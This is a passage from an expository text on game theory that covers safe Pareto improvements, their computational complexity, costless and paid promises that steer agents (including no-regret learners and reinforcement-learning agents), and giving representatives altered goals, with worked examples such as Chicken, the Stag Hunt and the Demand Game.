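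The agents in this construction don't do anything irrational. Each region's game has one equilibrium per colour and one for grey, and the principal assumes that the agents coordinate on one of them. The payoffs give no reason to expect the correspondences between regions, though focal points might. The problem remains co-NP-complete if the principal must include Assumptions 1 and 2, if all the games are small, and if the principal uses the Pareto ordering or cares only about Player 1. Deciding whether a list contains any safe improvement on a given game is just as hard.

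### Assumptions that make the problem easier

The problem becomes easier if the correspondences are *max-closed*, a condition that Oesterheld and Conitzer take from Peter Jeavons and Martin Cooper. Correspondences are max-closed if each game's outcomes can be ranked from low to high so that, for any two permitted pairs of outcomes, the pair with the higher outcome from each game is also permitted.

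One can picture the outcomes of two games as two columns of dots, with lines joining permitted pairs. If one line joins the upper left dot to the lower right one and another joins the lower left dot to the upper right one, a line must also join the two upper dots.

| | Second game ends low | Second game ends high |
|---|---|---|
| **First game ends high** | Permitted | Must also be permitted |
| **First game ends low** | Permitted or not | Permitted |

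These rankings can be anything, regardless of what the principal or the players prefer, as long as each game has the same ranking in all its correspondences. Map colouring with three colours has no suitable rankings. If a colour is not ranked lowest in either of two neighbouring regions, the condition would require that both regions can have that colour at the same time, which map colouring forbids. Each of the three colours would therefore have to be lowest in one of the two regions, but each region has only one lowest colour.

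If the correspondences are max-closed, the rules detect every contradiction. Suppose the procedure has stopped without crossing out all the pairs for any two games. Take the highest remaining outcome of one game and, from each other game, the highest outcome permitted with it. Let *h* and *k* be any two of these other outcomes. There is some outcome in *k*'s game, no higher than *k*, that fits *h*, because the procedure didn't cross out *h*. Likewise, *k* fits some outcome in *h*'s game that is no higher than *h*. By max-closedness, *h* and *k* fit each other. The chosen outcomes therefore form a scenario, so the assumptions are consistent.

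The principal can use this procedure to compare two games. For each pair of outcomes in which the new game's outcome is not at least as good as the original's, the principal assumes that the games end in that pair and runs the procedure again. If every such assumption leads to a contradiction, the new game is a safe improvement. Two games with four outcomes each have at most 16 such pairs, so the comparison takes polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

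Contrary to Oesterheld and Conitzer's Theorem 4, the rules are not always *complete* for max-closed correspondences, so one run may not cross out every impossible pair. In the following counterexample, the first two games can each end high or low, the third in A, B or C, and the fourth in X, Y or Z. The table lists all the restrictions.

| | Third game | Fourth game |
|---|---|---|
| **If the first game ends low** | A or C | X or Y |
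| **If the second game ends low** | B or C | Y or Z |
| **If the third game ends in C** | | X or Z |

The first two games can't both end low, because the third would then have to end in C and the fourth in Y, and C doesn't permit Y. The rules don't cross out this pair of low outcomes, because C and Y each fit both of them. This happens even though the correspondences are max-closed if we rank C lowest in the third game. Testing the pair separately reveals the contradiction. Oesterheld and Conitzer use a larger version of this example in their appendix to show that the rules are incomplete under a weaker condition.

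### Why one run is enough for Assumptions 1 to 4

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that any correspondences from Assumptions 1 to 4 are max-closed, and conclude that the rules are complete for them. The conclusion is correct, but it requires the correspondences to be *majority-closed* instead. This means that each game has a function that selects an outcome from any three, choosing the repeated outcome whenever at least two are the same, and that applying these functions to any three permitted pairs gives another permitted pair.

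To see why this is enough, suppose that the procedure has stopped and that the outcomes *a*, *b* and *c* of three games fit together. A fourth game then has an outcome that fits *a* and *b*, one that fits *a* and *c*, and one that fits *b* and *c*. The function selects an outcome from these three. Two of them fit *a*, and the third fits some outcome *a*′ of the first game. Since the majority of *a*, *a* and *a*′ is *a*, the selected outcome also fits *a*. By the same argument, it fits *b* and *c*. We can add further games in the same way, so every pair that the procedure leaves is part of a complete scenario. In the counterexample, the fourth game's three outcomes are X, Y and Z, and none of them fits the outcomes of all three other games.

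Assumption 4 (about similar but not isomorphic games) is majority-closed if we take the majority of each player's actions separately. The other assumptions only rule out outcomes or match single outcomes, or groups of them, one to one. Suitable functions exist for all four assumptions together. Correspondences between games with only two outcomes are always majority-closed, which is why colouring a map with two colours is easy. Kong and colleagues also give a faster procedure for majority-closed problems, which goes through the variables in a fixed order and then finds a solution without undoing any choice.

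### Infinitely many games

A principal that can set the agents' goals has infinitely many games to choose from, because it can assign any payoff to any outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if a safe improvement follows from assumptions about infinitely many games, it follows from finitely many of those games and assumptions, provided each game has finitely many outcomes. Logicians call this kind of result a *compactness* theorem.

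Suppose first that we can number the games 1, 2, 3 and so on. If no finite set of the assumptions is enough to guarantee the improvement, then for every *n*, the first *n* games have a scenario that fits the assumptions about them but in which the supposed improvement fails. Game 1 has finitely many outcomes, so infinitely many of these scenarios must share the same one. Of those, infinitely many must also share the same outcome for game 2, and so on. Together, these shared outcomes form a scenario for all the games. It fits all the assumptions, but the improvement fails in it, so the full set of assumptions doesn't guarantee the improvement either. For sets of games too large to number, such as all games with arbitrary real payoffs, the proof uses the axiom of choice.

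The theorem means that the rules remain complete when the principal applies Assumptions 1 to 4 to infinitely many games. But it doesn't show which finite set the principal needs or how large that set is.

### Searching for a better game

If the principal has no list of games to compare, it has to search for a better game itself. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) study this search for players who can jointly remove actions from a game and give their representatives new payoffs for the remaining outcomes. The players judge the results by their original payoffs. Deciding whether they have an SPI that changes more than the dominated actions is *NP-complete* under Assumptions 1 and 2. NP, the counterpart of co-NP, is the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and here that proof is the improved game.

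The correspondences are simple in this case, but the number of possible games is large. The players first remove all strictly dominated actions, which is easy. They then match each remaining action with a different action of the original game, so that every outcome corresponds to one that is at least as good for both players. Since they can set the representatives' payoffs freely, they can make the game with any such set of matched actions isomorphic to the reduced one. If each of two players has four actions and two of them remain, there are 12 ways to match each player's actions, or 144 for both players. If each has 20 actions and ten remain, there are more than 10²³.

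The proof that this is hard uses the problem of finding a copy of one network inside another. We can write a network as a table of payoffs, with 1 for each linked pair of points and 0 for every other pair. Matching actions so that no payoff falls is then like placing the small network on the large one so that every link lands on a link.

The search is feasible if few actions remain after removing the dominated ones. If the players have *m* actions in total and *l* remain, the search takes on the order of *m*ˡ steps, or about 2.6 million if four of 40 actions remain. These results assume that the players have the full table of payoffs. If they only have a compact description of the game, even finding the dominated actions can be hard.

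### Choosing a method

The principal's choice of method depends on its assumptions and on which games it can choose. The last column of the table shows what the principal can conclude if the method doesn't find a safe improvement.

| Situation | Method | If it finds no improvement |
|---|---|---|
| **A finite list, only Assumptions 1 to 4** | Run the rules once and check the remaining pairs | None follows from the assumptions |
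| **A finite list, other max-closed assumptions** | Test each bad pair separately | None follows from the assumptions |
| **A finite list, any assumptions** | Run the rules, then search for a scenario in which the new game does worse | None follows if the search finds such a scenario for every candidate; otherwise the question is open |
| **All games with fewer actions and new payoffs, under Assumptions 1 and 2** | Remove dominated actions, then try all ways to match the rest | None exists if the search was complete |

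Before relying on any of these methods, the principal should check that its assumptions are consistent. If no scenario fits them, every game counts as a strict safe improvement on every other, because there is no scenario in which it does worse. Two games that each appear strictly better than the other are therefore a clear warning sign that the assumptions are inconsistent.

When applying the rules reveals an inconsistency, two games are left without any permitted pair, and transitivity then removes the permitted pairs for all other games too. This would happen if the principal assumed it could remove weakly dominated actions, because the two orders of removal in the previous section's example give correspondences with no pair in common.

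For arbitrary assumptions, applying the rules may not reveal an inconsistency, as with the four regions and three colours. The principal then has to search for a scenario that fits all its assumptions, and finding one proves that they are consistent. If there is none, it can drop assumptions one at a time until some scenario fits the rest, which shows where the conflict lies but not which of the conflicting assumptions is wrong.

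## Paying agents to change the game

A principal that has no good game to choose may still be able to improve a bad one with money. In *K-Implementation*, first published in 2004, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) study an outsider that can't rewrite the rules, forbid actions or collect fines, but can promise to pay the agents depending on what they all do. They work out how much the outsider has to spend to get the outcome it wants, and show that it can get some outcomes without spending anything.

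They assume that the principal observes every agent's action, that the agents believe its promises, and that no agent plays a weakly dominated action. They don't assume that the agents reach an equilibrium. (The contradiction described earlier comes from removing weakly dominated actions one after another, whereas Monderer and Tennenholtz need only one round of removal.)

### Promises that cost nothing

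In the earlier Stag Hunt, the players get 8 each if both play high and 7 each if both play low. Suppose the principal promises 8 to any player who plays high alone.

| | Player 2 high | Player 2 low |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 high** | 8, 8 | 0 + 8, 4 |
| **Player 1 low** | 4, 0 + 8 | 7, 7 |

High now strictly dominates low. A player gets 8 from high whatever the other player does, while low gives her 4 if the other plays high and 7 if the other plays low. So both players play high, and the principal pays nothing because nobody plays high alone.

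No outcome of the original game gives either player more than 8, so the game with the promise is an SPI on the original. The principal needs only Assumption 1 (about dominated actions) to conclude this. But the promise has to be large enough. A promise of 5 would make high more attractive but not dominant, because a player still gets 7 from low if the other also plays low. If only one player then switched to high, the principal would pay 5, and the players would get 5 and 4 instead of 7 each.

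Monderer and Tennenholtz give a formula for the lowest cost of securing any target outcome *z*:

cost(*z*) = the sum, over all agents *i*, of max over *x*ᵢ of [*u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *z*₋ᵢ) − *u*ᵢ(*z*)].

Here *u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *z*₋ᵢ) is what agent *i* gets by playing *x*ᵢ while everyone else plays their part in *z*, so the term in brackets is what she gains by deviating alone. If everyone else plays their part, she must get at least as much from playing hers as from her best alternative. The principal has to pay any shortfall, because this case occurs. It can promise as much as necessary in other cases, because they never arise and it never has to pay.

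In a pure Nash equilibrium no agent gains by deviating alone, so every term is zero. Any other outcome has at least one positive term, so an outcome costs nothing to secure exactly when it is a pure Nash equilibrium.

In Chicken, this lets Alice's friend promise 4 to Alice if both players insist, and 4 to Bob if both yield.

| | Bob yields | Bob insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice yields** | 6, 6 + 4 | 3, 9 |
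| **Alice insists** | 9, 3 | 0 + 4, 0 |

Insisting is now dominant for Alice and yielding is dominant for Bob, so Alice gets her 9 and the friend keeps her money. Monderer and Tennenholtz use the same trick to stop two users from crowding onto one service provider. The fast provider is worth 6 to a lone user and the slow one is worth 4, and sharing halves either amount. The principal promises 10 to one user if both choose the fast provider and 10 to the other if both choose the slow one. The users then choose different providers, so the principal pays nothing.

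A principal who wants to treat Alice and Bob equally can toss a coin, advise the winner to insist and the loser to yield, and promise 4 to a player who follows the advice when the other doesn't. The promise makes yielding better for the loser whatever the winner does. If Bob loses, yielding gives him 3 instead of 0 if Alice insists, and 10 instead of 9 if she yields. Each player then gets 6 on average, and the principal again pays nothing because both follow the advice. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that a principal can bring about any *correlated equilibrium* at no cost. A correlated equilibrium is a random set of recommendations that each agent wants to follow if the others do, and every mixed equilibrium is one.

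### Buying cooperation

Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the principal has to pay for it. Each player could get 5 instead of 3 by defecting, so the principal must pay each of them 2 for cooperating, or 4 in total. It must also promise slightly more than 1 to a lone cooperator, who would otherwise get 0 rather than the 1 from defecting too, but it never has to pay this because both players cooperate.

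| Outcome secured | Payoffs in the game | Cost | Payoffs including payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both defect** | 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Only Alice cooperates** | 0, 5 | 1 | 1, 5 |
| **Both cooperate** | 3, 3 | 4 | 5, 5 |

Paying both players to cooperate raises their total payoff in the game from 2 to 6 and costs 4. Paying only Alice raises the total to 5 and costs 1. A principal that maximises the players' total minus its own spending would therefore pay one of two identical players to let the other exploit her. Neither player is worse off than under mutual defection, but nearly all the benefit goes to Bob.

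The fine of 3 that the players voted on earlier achieves full cooperation at no cost, because nobody defects and so nobody pays it. Fines are cheaper than rewards in this game because the principal can attach them to the actions it doesn't want. But to impose fines, a principal must be able to take money from the agents, and Monderer and Tennenholtz's principal can't.

### Accepting any of several outcomes

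A principal may accept any of several outcomes, and accepting more of them can reduce the cost. Suppose each of two players shows heads or tails, and Alice wins 1 from Bob if the coins match and loses 1 to him if they don't. The loser can always gain 2 by switching, so the principal must pay 2 to secure any single outcome but nothing if it accepts all four.

Finding the cheapest promises for a set is much harder than applying the formula for one outcome. Monderer and Tennenholtz gave a proof that the problem is hard in general and a fast algorithm for a variant in which every accepted action must remain undominated. Later researchers found that the proof was wrong and that the algorithm doesn't always find the cheapest promises. Chen, Haydn and colleagues (2022) then proved in *Game Implementation* that both problems are NP-hard even with two players. The original problem is NP-hard even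 if the principal only wants to know whether any free promises would work.

According to Chen and colleagues, the main difficulty is that the principal has to match each action it wants to rule out with an accepted action that will dominate it. With ten actions to rule out and ten accepted ones, there are ten billion ways to do this for a single player. The problem is easier when there are few players with few actions each, and Chen and colleagues repaired an earlier algorithm so that it works for many such games.

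### Doubts and mistakes

If the players don't believe the promise, they are playing the original game. Partial belief may not help either. In the Stag Hunt, a player who thinks the principal will pay with probability *r* values the promise at 8*r*, so high is dominant for her only if *r* is above 7/8. Doubling the promise to 16 lowers this threshold to 7/16, although a larger promise may be harder to believe.

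A player who believes the promise doesn't need to know whether the other player believes it too, because high is better for her either way. But if only one of them believes it, she may play high alone, and the principal then owes her 8 without getting the outcome it wanted. If a principal's promises work, it never has to pay, so it can't build a reputation for paying and needs another way to make its promises believable.

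Mistakes also cost money, as Monderer and Tennenholtz note. In the effort experiments described earlier, students lost 10 cents for each level by which their effort exceeded the lowest in the group. To secure the best equilibrium, the principal could refund this loss to everyone who chose the highest effort, 7. Choosing 7 would then always earn a student at least as much as any other choice, and the principal would pay refunds only if some students chose 7 and others chose less.

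The same experiments suggest how students would respond, because removing the cost of effort also made 7 weakly dominant. With that cost removed, 84% of students chose 7 at first and 96% did by the fifth round, but the refund is free only if everyone chooses 7. If 16 students choose independently, the probability that all of them choose 7 is about 6% at the first rate and 52% at the second. A single student who chose 1 would cost the principal $9 in refunds, while the whole group earns $20.80 when everyone chooses 7. A principal with many agents should therefore set money aside for refunds, even if the promise costs nothing in theory.

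### The price of a unique equilibrium

So far we have assumed that the principal can see what each agent does. Often it sees only the result of their joint work, so it can't promise a special reward to an agent who works alone.

Suppose two workers on a project each decide whether to work, which costs each worker who does so 1, or to shirk. The project succeeds with probability 1 if both work, 0.6 if one works and 0.3 if neither does. The principal can pay each worker a bonus *b* if the project succeeds.

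If the other worker works, working raises the probability of success by 0.4. The effort is then worthwhile if 0.4*b* is at least 1, so the bonus *b* must be at least 2.5. If the other worker shirks, working raises the probability by only 0.3, so the bonus must be at least 3.33.

With bonuses of 2.5 each, both working is an equilibrium, but so is both shirking. If both shirk, each gets 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75, while a lone worker would get only 0.6 × 2.5 − 1 = 0.5. To rule this out, the principal can offer one worker a bonus slightly above 3.33, so that he works whatever the other does. The other worker sees this offer and expects him to work, so she needs a bonus only slightly above 2.5.

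| Bonuses | Total | Can both shirk in equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| **2.5 and 2.5** | 5 | Yes |
| **3.33 and 2.5** | 5.83 | No |
| **3.33 and 3.33** | 6.67 | No |

The cheapest way to make joint work the only equilibrium is therefore to pay identical workers unequally. Economists call this *divide and conquer*. Ilya Segal's *Coordination and Discrimination in Contracting with Externalities* (2003) and Eyal Winter's *Incentives and Discrimination* (2004) are the classic treatments. With more workers, the principal ranks them and gives each a bonus that makes working worthwhile if everyone above him works, even if everyone below him shirks. The first worker needs the largest bonus because he must be willing to work alone.

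The inequality arises because each worker's effort adds more when the other works too. If the probabilities were 1, 0.7 and 0.3, the first worker would add 0.4 and the second only 0.3. Each would then need a bonus of 3.33 just to keep both working, and that bonus would also rule out joint shirking. A unique equilibrium would cost nothing extra, and the workers would get equal pay.

The extra 0.83 over the equal bonuses of 2.5 insures the principal against both workers shirking. If success is worth 10 to the principal, the extra is worth paying when the probability that both would shirk under the equal bonuses is more than about 24%. A principal could also choose an intermediate bonus. A worker who thinks the other is equally likely to work or shirk expects his own work to add 0.35 to the probability of success, so he works for slightly more than 2.86. Paying this to both costs 5.71 and treats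 them equally, but both may still shirk if each thinks the other probably will.

The unequal scheme could also fail if the workers resent it. If they compare bonuses, and dislike being behind (0.467) and ahead (0.331) as much as Nunnari and Pozzi's averages, the lower bonus of 2.5 is worth about 2.11 to the worker who gets it, and he shirks. The principal would have to raise the bonuses to about 3.58 and 2.84. The total of 6.42 is still less than the cost of equal bonuses that rule out joint shirking, but the saving falls from 0.83 to 0.25.

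Most of the cost in this example arises because the principal can't see who worked. If it could see effort, it could pay each worker slightly more than 1 for working, and the total would fall from 5.83 to about 2.

### Steering agents that learn

The promises above depend on agents recognising dominated actions. Many artificial agents instead learn from repeated play and may try bad actions for a while. A common minimal assumption about such agents is that they have *no regret*. An agent's regret after *T* rounds is what it would have earned by playing its best single action throughout, minus what it actually earned. A no-regret agent's average regret per round approaches zero, whatever the other agents do. With standard learning algorithms, regret grows roughly with the square root of *T*.

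Learning doesn't reliably lead agents to a good equilibrium. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) simulate a Stag Hunt in which learners end up in the worse equilibrium from most of the starting points shown. They then ask whether a principal can use payments to steer the agents to a better one. The principal knows the game and a bound on the agents' regret but not which algorithms they use.

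No fixed total budget is always enough to steer no-regret agents to a chosen equilibrium, even though securing one costs nothing when agents avoid dominated actions. Suppose two agents play a coordination game with a good and a bad equilibrium, and the principal can spend at most *B* over all rounds. The agents could play the bad equilibrium whenever it remains an equilibrium under the principal's offers. In other rounds, they could choose behaviour for which the principal has to pay more than 1/2 on average. That can happen at most 2*B* times before the money runs out, and the agents then play the bad equilibrium for ever. They still satisfy the no-regret assumption, because a limited number of bad rounds doesn't affect average regret in the long run.

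The principal can make the average payment per round approach zero. Zhang and colleagues rescale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and pay an agent only when it plays its part in the target equilibrium. The payment is a small bonus *α*, plus 1 if any other agent deviates.

1. The larger payment makes up for anything the agent could lose because others deviate. The bonus then makes the target action better than any other by at least *α*, whatever the others do.
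2. An agent that deviates in a fraction *δ* of the rounds therefore has an average regret of at least *αδ*. Since average regret approaches zero, so does *δ*.
3. A larger *α* makes deviations rarer but costs more in every round. With regret of order √*T*, the best compromise under this rule is an *α* that shrinks in proportion to *T* to the power of −1/4.

In the Stag Hunt above, where the highest payoff is 8, this means promising 8 to a player who plays high alone, as before, plus a small bonus for playing high. The next table applies the theorem's bounds to this game. It assumes that each agent's regret is at most √*T* when rewards are scaled so that the largest possible reward in a round, including payments, is 1.

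| Rounds | Share of rounds not ending in high, high | Average payment per player and round |
|---|---|---|
| **1 million** | At most 8.9% | At most 1.43 |
| **100 million** | At most 2.8% | At most 0.45 |
| **10 billion** | At most 0.9% | At most 0.14 |

After a million rounds, the guaranteed limit on payments is still larger than the 1 that each player gains from moving from low to high. These limits cover the worst behaviour that the assumption allows, so steering actual learners may cost much less. Zhang and colleagues tested a related payment rule on one learning algorithm in several standard games, including a simple form of poker. In most cases, capping individual payments at a fixed value of 8 or less was enough to bring the agents to the exact equilibrium in a finite number of rounds.

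### Games with several moves

Steering becomes more expensive when a game has several moves and the principal sees only the moves that agents actually make. In a hunt where players decide one after another and the first to go after hares ends the hunt, the principal never learns what the remaining players would have done, so it can't compensate the ones who would have hunted the stag.

Zhang and colleagues use a game of this kind to prove that no fixed cap on individual payments works for all games. With *n* players, the principal can safely reward a stag hunter only when she moves first in the hunt and the next player hunts hares. This happens so rarely that the reward must exceed *n*/2, on a scale where the best payoff is 1. Rewarding her in more common situations would be cheaper at first, but the principal would have to keep paying even after everyone hunted the stag.

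If the cap can grow with the number of rounds, *T*, the average payment can still approach zero. But its guaranteed upper bound shrinks only in proportion to *T* to the power of −1/8, so halving the bound takes 256 times as many rounds. In games where all players move once, at the same time, it takes 16 times as many.

Payments that fade to zero also can't steer agents to every mixed equilibrium. In a game where two players either match or mismatch, for example, the principal might want them to randomise independently, but the players can each settle on one action unless the principal keeps paying them not to. Zhang and colleagues show that the principal can solve this by also giving each agent private advice about what to play, like the coin toss in Chicken.

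### Learning what the agents want

In practice the principal may not know the agents' payoffs. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the principal can use the payments to learn much of what it needs to know.

Suppose a single agent gets 0.4 more from action A than from action B, and the principal wants to measure this difference. The principal could raise the payment for B until the agent switches, but a learning agent reacts to its whole history and may switch late. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the principal starts by paying 1 for either action. Each time the agent plays one action, the principal slightly lowers the payment for that action and raises the payment for the other. The average payments approach 0.8 for A and 1.2 for B, and the difference of 0.4 between them measures the agent's preference because it exactly cancels it.

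With several agents, the principal studies one at a time. It pays the others generously to play a particular combination of actions, measures the remaining agent's preferences, then moves on to the next combination. It also signals to each agent when the situation has changed, so that experience from one stage doesn't distort behaviour in the next. The number of rounds this takes grows as a power of the number of outcomes, and any method needs a number of rounds at least roughly proportional to the number of outcomes. Twenty agents with two actions each have more than a million outcomes, so the method suits small games.

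Once the principal knows the payoffs well enough, it can steer the agents to whatever gives it the highest value after payments. It may keep paying forever if that is worthwhile. A principal that gains 5 per round from mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and nothing otherwise, can pay 4 and keep 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that the principal's average result approaches the best it could have guaranteed had it known the payoffs from the start.

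But by watching agents play, a principal can learn only how they compare their own actions, not which outcomes they would like. Suppose we add 5 to each player's payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma whenever the other player defects. Defecting still gains a player 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so the players behave exactly as before. Yet mutual defection now gives them 6 each and mutual cooperation only 3. This doesn't matter to a principal that serves its own interests. One that wants to serve the players could learn from their play how to steer them, but it would have to ask them which outcomes they prefer, which gives them a reason to exaggerate.

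### Contracts for reinforcement learning agents

A principal may want to guide agents through a long sequence of different situations, where listing every outcome is impractical. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) use reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by rewards, so that the principal learns what to pay in each situation while the agents learn how to act. They describe their method as a way to learn the kind of promises that Monderer and Tennenholtz studied.

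In each situation, the principal offers a contract that lists a payment of zero or more for every possible result. The agent sees the contract and chooses an action that the principal can't see. The result determines the payment and influences which situation comes next.

In one such decision, with numbers from an example by Ivanov and colleagues, the agent chooses between a high-effort action and an effortless one. The high-effort action takes 0.8 of effort and succeeds with probability 0.9, while the effortless action succeeds with probability 0.1. Success is worth 14/9, or about 1.56, to the principal. The agent chooses the high-effort action if the payment for success is at least 1, because the higher chance of success then adds at least 0.8 to its expected payment, which covers the effort. With a payment of 1, the principal expects 0.9 × (14/9 − 1) = 0.5. Without a payment, it would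 expect about 0.16. If it could see the action, it could pay 0.8 for the effort directly and would expect 0.6.

When an agent makes many decisions, an early contract has to take account of later ones, because the agent also cares about the payments that its action will make available afterwards. Ivanov and colleagues therefore alternate between finding the agent's best behaviour under the current contracts and finding the principal's best contracts given how the agent responds. If the interaction lasts *T* decisions, this procedure reaches an equilibrium after at most *T* + 1 repetitions. In this equilibrium, the contract and the agent's response are optimal in every situation, including those that never come up.

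For larger problems, they replace the exact calculations with neural networks that estimate the long-term value of each choice. These estimates contain errors, and even a small error may lead an agent that is almost indifferent to choose the wrong action. The principal can guard against this by paying slightly more than the amount calculated from the estimates.

Their test with several agents is the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a 7 × 7 grid for 50 steps. An agent gets five times as much reward for a coin of its own colour as for one of the other colour. The agents' total reward is highest if each collects only its own colour, but each gains by taking the other's coins too. The principal tries to maximise this total while paying as little as possible. It first learns its contracts with access to the agents' learning process, then faces newly trained agents that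 it can influence only through payments.

In these tests, the learned contracts came close to an equilibrium. Ivanov and colleagues also compared them with a simpler payment scheme they wrote by hand. With the same amount of money, the simpler scheme led to a significantly lower total reward because it targeted payments less precisely. This is encouraging for a principal with a limited budget, but the game has only two agents, and the principal could first train on their learning process. A company that pays agents built by other firms usually wouldn't have that access.

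### Private information, side deals and rival payers

Even an unlimited budget may not be enough if the principal has to offer the same payments to agents with different preferences. Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example in which an agent can be one of two types, and only the agent knows which. The principal wants the first type to choose up and the second to choose down. The first type chooses up only if the principal pays at least 7 more for up than for down. The second chooses down only if the principal pays at least 1 more for down than for up. Because the principal sees only the action, it has to offer both types the same payments, and no payments satisfy both conditions.

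One exception is an auction of several goods, where bidders might all agree to bid only on certain bundles because listing a value for every possible bundle takes too long. The principal can't tell whether a bid is honest, but it can see whether the bid keeps to the agreed bundles. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that, in a common type of auction, the principal can get bidders to keep to these bundles at no cost by promising to reward those who do so when others don't. The auction must never give a bidder goods that add nothing to the value of their bid, and the agreed bundles must fit together in certain ways.

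Agents can also exploit promises by making side deals. When Alice's friend promises Bob 4 if both players yield, Alice and Bob can get 16 in total by yielding, but only 12 from the outcome the friend wants. Alice would lose 3 by yielding, so Bob could offer her 5 to do so. She would then end up with 11 and he with 5, both more than they would otherwise get, and the friend would have to pay. The promise in the Stag Hunt is safer because, even with the promised 8, a lone high player and her partner get 12 in total, less than the 16 they get if both play high. If the principal promised more than 12, the players could gain by having only one of them play high and splitting the money, so the principal shouldn't promise much more than it needs to.

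The guarantees for learning agents allow some coordination. Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that a single program could even choose all the agents' actions, as long as each agent has no regret. But the guarantees don't cover deals in which an agent gives up its own earnings for a share of another's, because that agent has regret as the principal measures it.

Finally, someone else may also be making promises. Suppose Alice's friend makes the promises described earlier and Bob's friend makes the mirror-image promises, with 4 for Bob if both players insist and 4 for Alice if both yield.

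| | Bob yields | Bob insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice yields** | 10, 10 | 3, 9 |
| **Alice insists** | 9, 3 | 4, 4 |

Either friend's promises alone would have decided the game's outcome at no cost. Together, the two sets of promises create two new equilibria, one in which both players yield and one in which both insist. In either case, the friends pay a total of 8, and neither gets the outcome their promises were meant to secure.

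## Giving representatives different goals

An outsider who pays the agents changes what they get from each outcome. Players who send representatives can instead change what the representatives try to achieve, while the players' own payoffs stay the same. The players together are then the principal. A representative might be a human negotiator with a contract or an AI system whose user sets its goal.

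This helps in games like Chicken. As we saw, an isomorphic version of Chicken can be a safe improvement without outside resources only if the agents play for something other than their own payoffs.

### The Demand Game

The main example in Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2022 paper involves two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each country lets a commission decide whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert, because it trusts the commission's judgement more than its own. Aliceland's payoff comes first.

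| | Army, demand | Army, yield | No army, demand | No army, yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Army, yield** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **No army, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **No army, yield** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Both actions with an army strictly dominate both actions without one. Against an armed rival, an unarmed country gets −5 and an armed one gets at least −3. Against an unarmed rival, an armed country gets 5 and an unarmed one gets at most 2. So by Assumption 1, only the four outcomes in the top left corner matter. These form a game similar to Chicken, with war in place of the crash.

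Now suppose the countries agree to forbid their commissions from raising an army. They also agree that the commissions must value an unarmed clash, in which both countries demand the desert, at −3 each, although it is really worth 1 to each country. The commissions then face a game isomorphic to the top left corner, so by Assumption 2 they demand the desert exactly when they would have done so with an army.

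| The original game would end with | Commissions' payoffs in the new game | Aliceland's payoff | Bobbesia's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demanding (war) | −3, −3 | −3 → 1 | −3 → 1 |
| Aliceland demanding, Bobbesia yielding | 2, 0 | 2 → 2 | 0 → 0 |
| Aliceland yielding, Bobbesia demanding | 0, 2 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 2 |
| Both yielding | 1, 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |

The new game is therefore an SPI. It replaces war with a harmless clash and leaves everything else as it was. In the mixed equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in sixteen. The new instructions would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

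The false value of −3 is essential. If the countries abolished their armies but let the commissions play for the true payoffs, demanding would strictly dominate yielding, because it gives 1 instead of 0 if the other commission demands and 2 instead of 1 if it yields. Both commissions would demand the desert and each country would get 1, so a country that would have got 2 in the original game would be worse off. The false value gives each commission the same reason to yield that it had when a clash meant war.

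### When only one player changes goals

In the Demand Game, both countries have to change their instructions, but in some games only one player has to. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a *unilateral* SPI. Their example is the pair of robots from the first section, one of which can steal from a resource that the other guards. In the full version, the robots must also choose between two projects. Alice, who owns the first robot, prefers one project, and Bob prefers the other.

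| | Guard, Bob's project | Guard, Alice's project | Free access, Bob's project | Free access, Alice's project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Steal, Bob's project** | 2, 4 | 1, 1 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| **Steal, Alice's project** | 1, 1 | 4, 2 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| **Refrain, Bob's project** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 5 | 3, 2 |
| **Refrain, Alice's project** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 5, 3 |

Stealing strictly dominates refraining for Alice's robot. Once Bob's robot expects theft, guarding strictly dominates free access. This again leaves the top left corner, where the robots can't use dominance to choose a project.

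1. Alice forbids her robot to steal. Free access then strictly dominates guarding, which leaves the bottom right corner.
2. Bob's payoffs there are each exactly 1 higher than in the top left corner, but Alice's are not a rescaled version of her old ones. She therefore tells her robot to value these four outcomes at 2, 1, 1 and 4, as in the top left corner.
3. The two corners are now isomorphic, so the robots choose the same projects as they would have done. Bob gains 1 in every case, and Alice gains 1 or 2.

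If Alice skipped the second step, her robot might give way more easily. In the original game, it should choose her project if it thinks Bob's robot will choose it too with probability above 1/4. With her true payoffs in the bottom right corner, the threshold rises to 1/3. The robot might then settle for Bob's project, worth 3, when it would otherwise have won hers, worth 4.

Bob only has to let his robot see Alice's instructions. But if Alice can commit her robot to a course of action, she could also order it not to steal and to work on her project. Bob's best reply is to join in, which gives her 5, the most she can get without theft.

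Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that this view is often right, but they doubt that the first player can always count on a best reply. Bob might have got 4 in the original game, and Alice's order leaves him with 3. He may have committed to punishing such tricks, want a reputation for resisting them, or be angry. If he guards the resource out of spite, both owners get 0. In the ultimatum game, standard theory predicts that responders will accept even a tiny share, yet people often agree on an equal split.

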